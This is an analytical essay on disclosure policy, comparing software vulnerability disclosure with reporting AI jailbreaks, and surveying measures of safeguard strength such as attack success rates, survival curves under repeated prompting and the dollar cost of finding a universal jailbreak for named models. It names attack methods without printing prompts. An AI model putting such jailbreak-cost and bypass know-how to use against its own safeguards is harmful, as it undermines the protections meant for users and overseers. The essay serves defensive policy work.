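Much of the economic work on disclosure is about timing. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu modelled a public body that learns of a flaw and sets a protected period, during which it tells only the developer. The developer decides when to release a fix. It pays for the work but bears only part of its customers' losses, so it typically takes longer than is best for society. A shorter protected period pushes it to work faster.

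In this model, extra time does not always produce a better fix. If temporary workarounds let some users protect themselves without a fix, the public body can justify publishing earlier, but users who cannot protect themselves may then suffer more attacks.

A simpler calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *d* be the damage per day while the flaw is secret and *t* the number of days until it is fixed. Publication raises the daily damage to *D* but may shorten the time to *T*. Publishing at once does less harm than secrecy if:

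**D × T < d × t**

These figures are invented:

| What the finder does | Damage per day | Days until the fix | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | €1,000 | 300 | €300,000 |
| Publishes, and the developer is quick | €20,000 | 10 | €200,000 |
| Publishes, and the developer is slow | €20,000 | 30 | €600,000 |
| Tells the developer, with a deadline | €1,000 | 90 | €90,000 |

Immediate publication is better than silence here only if the fix takes less than 15 days. A private report is better than either if the developer acts on it. If the developer ignores the report and there is no deadline, the outcome is the same as in the first row.

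The calculation assumes that everybody installs the fix the day it comes out, which never happens, and that the method stays secret until then. If nobody is using the attack yet, *d* is zero and immediate publication can only add damage, unless another attacker would have found the flaw before the developer fixed it.

### Why AI research may be different

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned AI researchers against borrowing their publication habits from computer security. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders because a fix usually exists and can spread quickly and cheaply. Publishing a method for producing convincing fake text or video may not favour them, because the method exploits weaknesses in people and institutions that a software update can't fix.

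In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, whether publication does more good than harm depends on what attackers and defenders would have known without it, how well each can use it, how much effort defenders will put into a solution, and whether a good solution is possible. These factors differ between fields. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers cannot assume that publishing helps defenders, but not that AI research should be secret.

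The difference between a closed service and released weights matters at least as much as the difference between AI and software. A jailbreak for a closed service is closer to a software flaw, and in some ways easier to deal with, because one company can fix it for everyone. This table applies the arguments for publication to both:

| Argument | When it holds | Jailbreak of a closed service | Attack on released weights |
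|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers already know | Most likely users have the method or could find it cheaply | True of widely shared prompts, doubtful for a new universal jailbreak | True of removing ordinary refusals, doubtful for a new attack on a tamper-resistant safeguard |
| Defenders need the details | Many people must act | Mostly the provider, and other providers with the same weakness | Mostly people outside the model, such as companies that screen DNA orders |
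| Publicity forces a fix | The developer can act but has not | Strong if the provider ignores a private report | Can improve the next model, but not existing copies |
| Secrecy fails in the end | Defenders would not use the extra time | Weak, since a fix may take only weeks | Stronger, since the weakness is permanent, though delay still helps outside defenders |

For released weights, *T* in the formula has no limit. Publishing a new attack on them can still be worthwhile if it leads other defenders to reduce the daily damage, or if it stops a developer from releasing a more dangerous model with the same safeguard. The second benefit doesn't require publishing the steps of the attack. Maiwald and colleagues found that $47 to $79 of computing could undo the filtering in their largest protein model. That finding is useful to any developer relying on filtering, while the price alone gives an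 attacker little help.

The best time to report a weakness in an open model's safeguards is before the developer releases the weights. Until then, the developer can still repair the safeguard or cancel the release.

### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Most software companies and researchers have settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The details vary, but it usually works like this:

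1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the developer, with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. If the developer doesn't respond, the finder can go to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in the United States, which has done this work since 1988.
2. The developer or coordinator confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The coordinator looks for other products with the same flaw and tells their developers.
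4. Everyone agrees on an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero research team allows 90.
5. The developers prepare their fixes and release them, ideally on the same day.
6. The coordinator publishes an advisory that tells users what to do, and the finder can publish their own account and take the credit.

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder may publish if the embargo ends without a fix. Without that threat, the finder could only request a fix. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave put it, no single company owns the flaw or can suppress the finding indefinitely.

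The Radboud researchers followed a version of this process with the MIFARE Classic. They told the Dutch government and NXP about their attack in March 2008 and held back the full paper until October. NXP went to court to stop publication, but the judge refused, reasoning that any damage would come from the flaws in the chip and not from the article. Seven months was far too short to replace some 200 million cards. An embargo that allows enough time to fix software may end long before owners can replace hardware.

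Embargoes also leak, as the PHP developers found in October 2026. Telling more developers about a flaw can get more products fixed, but it also makes a leak more likely. Attackers can work out a flaw from its fix, so the race to exploit it begins in step 5, even if the advisory says very little.

### Reporting a jailbreak

In AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI proposed adapting this system to AI safeguards. They call a jailbreak a "safeguard bypass". According to the trade magazine Professional Security, they developed principles for bounty and disclosure programmes based on the NCSC's existing guidance for software.

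Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports the two agencies' advice that a developer should define clearly what counts as a success, address known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track, reproduce and share. The agencies warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They left several difficult questions open, including how to handle a jailbreak that works on several companies' models and how public the programmes should be.

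The advice to make reports easy to reproduce also creates a risk. A report that lets anyone at the company easily repeat an attack is a script in the certification sense, so a collection of such reports would be valuable to attackers. A company that asks for them needs to guard them well.

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies from the product lists of the research firm Gartner. They found no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI problems in their policies.

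Only 8% of companies that provide AI models had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, compared with 68% of those that sell data science platforms, many of which are harder for an attacker to reach. A company with a channel may still not accept reports of jailbreaks. Policies treated jailbreaking as within scope only 27% of the time, compared with 90% for model theft. A promise not to prosecute researchers appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not.

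By August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still considered the disclosure system broken. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a formal route for reporting jailbreaks. Both required researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. It was also unclear whether a researcher who had signed could warn a second company whose model had the same weakness, which is step 3 of the normal process.

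After the government's order over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set up a newer, more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model, which requires no such agreement. Researchers can publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected companies, but the programme doesn't pay them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want four changes that companies could make at once:

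- Confidentiality agreements should cover the prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They should also allow reports to governments and other affected companies.
- Companies should publish how they grade a jailbreak's severity, ideally with an independent appeal.
- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover every serious type of harm.
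- Companies should regularly share data on jailbreaks and how to stop them.

They would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. It would tell all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set an embargo and pay the finder. It would also publish how long each company takes to fix its models, which would supply some of the missing evidence on the half-life of jailbreaks. Researchers from several American universities took a first step in July 2026 by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

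Google objects that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. If that is right, an embargo of a few months would often end before the fix was ready. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The classifier that Anthropic trained for Fable 5 in under three weeks supports their claim, although it also blocked more harmless requests. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported a jailbreak himself, so both may benefit from looser rules on what researchers can publish. Companies that grade their own failures in private also have an interest in these rules.

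### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can fix the flaw within a few months. That was doubtful for weaknesses that AI companies found in late 2026. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

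The companies told the US government and kept their methods secret. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects secret government systems, urged the owners of such systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist quantum computers. Officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. The companies say the new US standards do not have the same weaknesses.

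Accounts differ on what the NSA asked of the companies. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. One of them said that Anthropic's pause began in October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports and said that it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

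Reuters also described rules that the NSA was considering. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

Hardly anyone in this dispute wants the companies to publish their attacks now, but people disagree about whether the companies should keep looking for more. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time, but opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived years of attempts to break it, and Goldwasser sees no way to keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories.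 She is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

The case for a pause rests largely on the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to make progress of its own. A thief could catch up without doing the original research, whereas a pause would leave no new research to steal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and who sees the results.

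That protection lasts only until someone else makes the same discovery, so defenders should use the time it gives them. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic made a discovery in October 2026 and a rival repeated it 90 days later, the rival would have it in January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of that year, though they expect to finish the critical ones earlier. Most other organisations will probably take longer. The rival could also need much more than 90 days, because the discoveries came from unreleased models and even a capable model may miss the weakness.

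A pause could also slow the testing of the replacements. The NSA's advice surprised the security expert Bruce Schneier, who writes in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that the post-quantum methods are all relatively new. The attack on HAWK, which Anthropic published openly in July, showed how AI can find a weakness in a new method before anyone depends on it.

*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) offers the Clipper Chip as a precedent. The US government proposed this encryption device in 1993, with a way for officials to obtain the keys, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze then found a serious flaw in it. The case is a good argument for letting outsiders examine new designs, but a weaker guide to publishing attacks on systems already in wide use, because few people relied on the Clipper Chip and so publishing its flaw put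 few at risk.

Keeping an attack on encryption secret may protect messages that adversaries have already recorded, an advantage that secrecy lacks for most software flaws. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Those copies can't be updated, so each year that the attack stays secret may protect them, even after every live system has changed.

### Between silence and full publication

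The companies announced that weaknesses exist but withheld the attack and the names of the affected systems. This gave defenders a reason to hurry, but not enough information to decide what to replace first. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the silence caused panic, and that a rushed upgrade costs more than a planned one and can disable important systems.

It did not fully keep the secret either. Soghoian writes that one cryptographer inferred a likely target from the choice of algorithms in the NSA's guidance, and Schneier reported a similar claim from a source he considered reliable. Neither has confirmed it publicly, but other experts learn where to look from such hints, as they did from the first MIFARE announcement.

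Publishing a finding without a tool works better when defenders need only a little time and the tool is hard to build. This approach may have worked for Trail of Bits' unreleased PHP exploit, though the rapid fixes and shutdowns may explain the outcome instead. Withholding a jailbreak's exact wording probably achieves less if the description is clear, because an attacker can try many wordings in an afternoon.

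Delaying publication is only as useful as the work defenders do in the meantime. For a closed service, a few weeks may be enough to train and test a filter. If the model's weights have already been released, a delay cannot lead to a fix, so it makes sense only if someone has specific work to finish on defenses outside the model, such as tightening the checks on dangerous materials.

The remaining option is to tell only selected defenders, which is Swire's information-sharing case. Government experts already do this kind of work with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. A company can also share a capability this way. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*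 (2026) reports. This gives defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same model.

Somebody has to choose whom to trust, and may exclude people whose help is needed. Soghoian understands that the cryptographers who know about the December findings have promised secrecy, so they cannot correct mistaken rumours. Under the rules Reuters describes, some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

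## How should a security rating allow for later attackers?

A method that defenders keep secret today may be public next year. A rating based on the first attacker's effort can therefore go out of date while buyers still rely on it, even if the laboratory scored the attack correctly at the time.

For the MIFARE Classic, about ten months passed between the first announcement and an attack that took less than a second. That is a sixth of the life of a five-year certificate.

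A certification scheme can reassess its ratings when circumstances change, as the EU scheme mainly does, or base them on a later attacker from the start, as Breier and Hou propose.

### How the EU rechecks a certificate

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), a certificate can last up to five years, or longer if the national certification authority approves. During that time the holder, usually the product's developer, has to watch for news of weaknesses in the product and in the components it depends on. If a possible weakness turns up, the holder analyses its effect and, where applicable, calculates the attack potential. The result decides what happens to the certificate:

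| Result of the analysis | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only an attacker above the certified level could exploit the weakness | The certificate stands, and the holder keeps watching the weakness |
| An attacker within the certified level could exploit it, and a fix is possible | The holder proposes a fix, and the certification body reviews the certificate |
| An attacker within the certified level could exploit it, and no fix is possible | The certification body withdraws the certificate |

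A product can therefore lose its certificate even though nothing in it has changed. Withdrawing the certificate stops the holder from advertising the product as certified, but it does not protect the copies that people already use.

The scheme also allows for a general change in threats. In a *reassessment*, the original laboratory repeats the parts of its work that the new threats affect, mainly the vulnerability analysis, and reuses the rest. Under the European Commission's December 2025 amendment to the regulation, if the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

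Since the amendment, a reassessment must use the scoring rules in force when it begins, which may be newer than those used for the original certificate. If a new version of the smartcard rules reclassifies a tool from specialised to standard, an attack that needs the tool in both identification and exploitation loses four points, which could move the product down a band.

The weak point is that somebody has to start a reassessment, because the rules on review set no regular interval for it. A holder can ask for a review when the certificate has less than nine months left, when something relevant has changed, or to confirm that the product still resists current attacks. But a holder who suspects a problem has little reason to ask, because they lose the certificate if the product fails reassessment.

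Certification bodies can also start a review themselves, and national authorities must check a sample of at least 4% of certificates each year. If the authorities checked only 4% a year, and never the same certificate twice, 80% of five-year certificates would expire without being sampled. The authorities choose their samples by risk, so they may check the more important products more often.

A certificate covers one exact version of a product, so it does not cover a new version that fixes a weakness. The European Commission treats removing an exploitable weakness as a major change, which requires a new evaluation. To avoid leaving users exposed in the meantime, a developer can have its update process certified in advance, then release a fix for a critical weakness while the laboratory is still evaluating it. ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) give examples of changes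 that do and do not require laboratories to repeat earlier work.

### Four rules for rating a later attacker

Breier and Hou designed their rules for attacks on car electronics, where a part may stay in use much longer than five years:

1. **Rate the follower.** The analyst assumes that the attacker is repeating a known attack, unless evidence shows that every unit requires its own search for the right settings.
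2. **Assume the widest relevant access.** Of all the people who could cause the damage in question, the analyst picks the one with the most access. If every car of a type holds the same secret, that person is someone who buys a spare part and studies it without a time limit.
3. **Give no credit for untested resistance.** Until there is evidence that a part resists attack, it gets the score of an unprotected part facing a follower.
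4. **Change the score only on evidence.** Once evidence exists, the analyst sets each factor to the level that the evidence supports, and the rating refers to that evidence.

If an attack could do major harm but only to one car, a summary of an evaluation by the supplier or a third party is enough evidence. The analyst needs reviewable test results from production-like hardware if the attack could spread to other cars, if it could defeat a check that other protections depend on, or if someone has already published a comparable attack.

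Describing the protections earns no credit under these rules, because a protection can be present but work poorly. Breier and Hou cite a simple error check that was ineffective against laser attacks and a countermeasure whose operation leaked information.

In their worked example, a car's gateway computer keeps its communication keys inside a security module, and the supplier provides an evaluation summary that covers this use. Based on the summary, extracting the keys scores 27 points, which makes the attack very unlikely to be feasible and gives a risk of 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. Without the summary, the same attack scores 8 and the risk is 5. If somebody published an attack on that family of modules, the summary would no longer be enough to justify the 27, and the supplier would have to produce test results.

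This caution means that some suppliers will pay to test hardware that would have resisted attack anyway. Breier and Hou applied their rules to the ten published attacks in their review, assuming that each could do at least major harm. The rules would have required test results in eight cases and documents in two. Because all ten attacks had succeeded, this comparison could reveal dangers that the rules miss, but not how often they require unnecessary tests.

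### What reopens a rating

Even a rating for a follower can become outdated. Breier and Hou list three events that should reopen one:

- The design changes, or the analyst has to consider a new kind of attacker.
- The analyst adds an entry to either of two lists kept for each component. One records its secret keys and whether other units share them. The other records the decisions that protect the rest of the system, such as whether to accept an update.
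- Somebody publishes an attack on a family of components that the product uses.

The third event covers more than news of a weakness in the product itself. For example, a car maker would have to reassess its cars when researchers break a related chip, even if no one has yet tried the attack on those cars.

None of the three events covers skilled work becoming easier in general. An AI agent that can turn old research papers into working programs makes many attacks easier, even if the design hasn't changed and nothing new has been published. An EU reassessment could treat this as a change in the threat environment, but only if somebody requests one. A scheme could avoid relying on such a request by adding a fourth event, such as a specified improvement in how well AI agents reproduce published attacks.

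### Can one total describe an attack?

The smartcard rules score both the first attacker and later ones, but they add the two scores together, and the total can hide how little a later attacker has to do. The two products below are invented, and the points come from ENISA.

| Factor | Product A, identification | Product A, exploitation | Product B, identification | Product B, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
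| Elapsed time | Over a month: 5 | Under a day: 3 | Over a month: 5 | Over a month: 8 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts: 7 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the target | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Access | 10–29 samples: 1 | Under 10 samples: 0 | Under 10 samples: 0 | Under 10 samples: 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke: 5 | Standard: 2 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
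| **Total** | **24** | **7** | **15** | **16** |

Both products score 31, just enough for the top rating of "high". But once the instructions are public, a proficient person can break product A within a day using ordinary equipment, while product B still takes an expert more than a month.

ENISA adds the scores because the two phases together make up the complete attack. The sum fairly describes what the first attack requires, but a later attacker does not have to repeat the identification phase. Laboratories record the two parts separately in their reports, but according to the European Commission, the label that a holder may put on a certified product shows only the assurance level and the AVA_VAN level. If the exploitation score were published next to them, buyers could see what a later attacker needs, without any change to the scale.

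Breier and Hou also describe a way to compare attacks without adding points. One attack *dominates* another if it can do at least the same damage and requires no more of any of the five factors. Suppose that the attacks on products A and B do the same damage. A follower needs less time, skill and equipment to attack product A, and no more knowledge or access, so the attack on A dominates for followers. The attack on B dominates for first attackers, so product A is harder to break the first time but easier to break again, even though the two totals are equal.

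This method gives no answer when one attack takes more time and the other more skill. Someone then has to decide how many weeks of work should count the same as an expert's training. Schröder and Breier, in work on AI models for automated driving cited by Breier and Hou, concluded that an attacker's effort cannot be expressed as a single value. A pass or fail decision may still require a total, but the rating should also show the levels used to calculate it.

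Another objection is that analysts score the same attack differently. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who reported from within the car industry that the method gives inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality. Analysts disagreed especially about the window of opportunity. Breier and Hou also cite Kamtam and colleagues, who found that this factor did not separate remote attacks from physical ones and estimated it by simulation instead of expert judgement.

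Analysts can agree on a rating that fails to separate easy attacks from hard ones. The car industry's standard includes two other example methods, and both rate every attack that needs physical access as "very low" feasibility. One of them multiplies four values. If an attack needs physical access, the result is at most 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Analysts using this method will agree, but they will give the same rating to an open port that leads to a secret shared by a whole fleet and to a key inside a tested security chip. A method that allows some disagreement can be more useful, as long as analysts publish their reasons and others can change a doubtful level and recalculate.

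### Measures for AI safeguards

People who test AI safeguards rarely use the five factors. They have developed several measures of their own, most of which describe the first attacker.

**Expert hours** are the time a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's 40-fold increase is measured in expert hours. An expert can improvise, unlike a fixed test, but the result depends on who does the work and which methods they already know. One expert's time provides no margin of error, and if the search fails, the hours spent are only a minimum for the time needed.

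**Success rate** is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. The rate is easy to calculate and compare, but an answer on the first attempt counts the same as one on the two-hundredth.

**A discounted success rate** gives less credit to slow successes. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, score each request as:

**max(0, S − c × (K/N)²)**

*S* is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. *K* is the number of extra queries to the model after the first, *N* is the maximum allowed, and *c* sets the size of the penalty. The final result is the average score over all requests. Menon and Cheng set *c* to 0.2, so a success on the first query scores 1 and a success on the last allowed query scores 0.8.

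They tested three published attack methods on three small open models:

| Method | Maximum steps | Success rate | Discounted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 250 | 46–54% | 39–45% |
| PAIR | 20 | 17–60% | 14–48% |
| PAP | 1 | 16–61% | 16–61% |

PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its score on every model, the largest penalty the formula allows. Menon and Cheng suggest that each of its steps uses more resources. A simpler explanation is that PAIR used all 20 steps every time, so the calculation counted every success as late. For PAIR, the discounted rate therefore gives no information beyond the ordinary rate.

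The penalty also depends on the chosen limit. A success after 20 extra queries scores 0.8 if the limit is 20, but 0.999 if the limit is 250. Tests with different limits are therefore hard to compare.

Menon and Cheng penalise extra queries because each one gives a provider another chance to notice the attack. The penalty makes sense for a closed service but not for released weights, because no provider sees those queries.

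**Survival curves** show how many attempts a model withstands. Medical researchers use them to study how long patients live after treatment. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, sent each of 60 harmful prompts to three small models, repeating the same wording until it worked or had failed ten times. The share of prompts that have still not worked after *t* attempts is:

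**S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)**

For each attempt, *n* is the number of prompts that had not worked before that attempt, and *d* is the number that worked on it. If six of 60 prompts work on the first attempt and three of the remaining 54 work on the second, the result is 0.9 × 0.944, or 85%.

| Model | Prompts that had not worked after 5 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
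| Qwen 3 (4B) | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 92% | 90% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |

For Phi-3 Mini, 43% of the prompts worked within the first five attempts. Of the rest, about 16% worked in the next five. An attacker who repeats a prompt gains most from the first few attempts, at least on this model. The results may not apply to large commercial models with separate filters. An AI model judged the answers, and in a separate check its judgments differed from human labels 17% of the time.

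In this small test, counting would give the same percentages. The formula is useful when some tests end early, for example because a provider closes the account after four attempts. It can still use those four attempts without assuming that the fifth would have failed.

Researchers could use the same method to measure the half-life of a jailbreak by counting days instead of attempts and noting when the curve drops to 50%.

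**The dollar cost of finding a jailbreak** is the main measure in the AI Security Leaderboard, which Timm and colleagues built from tests in July 2026. It estimates what an attacker would spend before finding one universal jailbreak in a given subject area:

**cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for duplicates**

A candidate is one combination of known techniques. The imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker tries the remaining candidates on 95 more requests, 103 in total, to check that they work reliably. If a share *s* of candidates passes the short test, the average number of attempts per candidate is 8 + *s* × 95. The estimated effort is also adjusted upward when the successful candidates are variations on one idea, because ten near-copies are about as hard to find as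 a single jailbreak.

Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the short test, the attacker has to try 50 candidates, and the correction for duplicates is a factor of 2. The average candidate takes 17.5 attempts, so the jailbreak costs 0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $35.

| Model | Cost in biology | Cost in the four other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Over $14,200 | $102–206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Over $14,200 | $307–581 |
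| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Grok 4.5 is among the hardest models to break in biology and the cheapest to break in every other area, so a single price for each model would be misleading. The $14,200 figure is a lower bound from a search that found no universal jailbreak. If one exists among candidates of this kind, Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that finding it would cost at least that much. The bound partly reflects the size of the search, and a search twice as large that still found nothing would double it. A different kind of attack could be cheaper.

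The exact prices depend on how the attacker works. Without the short test, the costs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rise roughly five to eleven times, but the models stay in the same order. The prices are also for an attacker who already has the team's software. They are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

The dollar rating is the cost of finding a jailbreak. Someone who copies a published one pays only for the queries, which may cost a few cents. A model in the ">$14,200" group could therefore become as cheap to misuse as any other model on the day somebody posts a working jailbreak.

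### What a rating would have to state

A rating that allows for later attackers needs at least five entries. The three AI systems below are invented.

| Entry | Service X | Service Y | Released model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker's cost | $15,000 | $300 | $15,000 |
| Follower's cost per use | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Time to fix | 30 days | 1 day | No fix possible |
| Share of copies that a fix can reach | 100% | 100% | 0% |
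| Date of the estimate | December 2026 | December 2026 | December 2026 |

An attacker who wants continuous access has to find a new jailbreak after every fix. That costs $15,000 every 30 days on service X, or $500 a day, compared with $300 a day on service Y. A rating based only on the first attacker's cost would make service X look 50 times as secure, but service Y's faster fixes make up for most of that difference. This assumes that each new jailbreak costs as much as the last and that the attacker finds it immediately.

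Breaking model Z costs $15,000, the same as breaking service X, but the money has to be spent only once. Spread over a year, that is $41 a day, and the daily average keeps falling after that. If the first attacker shares the result, everyone else can use it indefinitely for $1 per use. Model Z therefore rates well on discovery cost and very badly on reuse cost.

Nobody can measure the follower's cost before an attack exists. For Claude Fable 5, the Leaderboard could supply the first attacker's cost, "over $14,200 with this search method, July 2026", but not the follower's. Breier and Hou's third rule suggests that raters should assume a jailbreak will be cheap to copy until tests show otherwise, for example by showing that every user needs different wording.

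Raters should estimate the time to fix from past cases rather than promises. They should count from the day the method starts to spread until a fix blocks the method itself, not only the published wording.

For products between a closed service and released weights, the share of copies that can be fixed may be much larger than the share that owners actually fix, as with the Kia and Hyundai software. A rating should give both figures if they are available, because copies without the fix remain just as easy for later attackers to attack.
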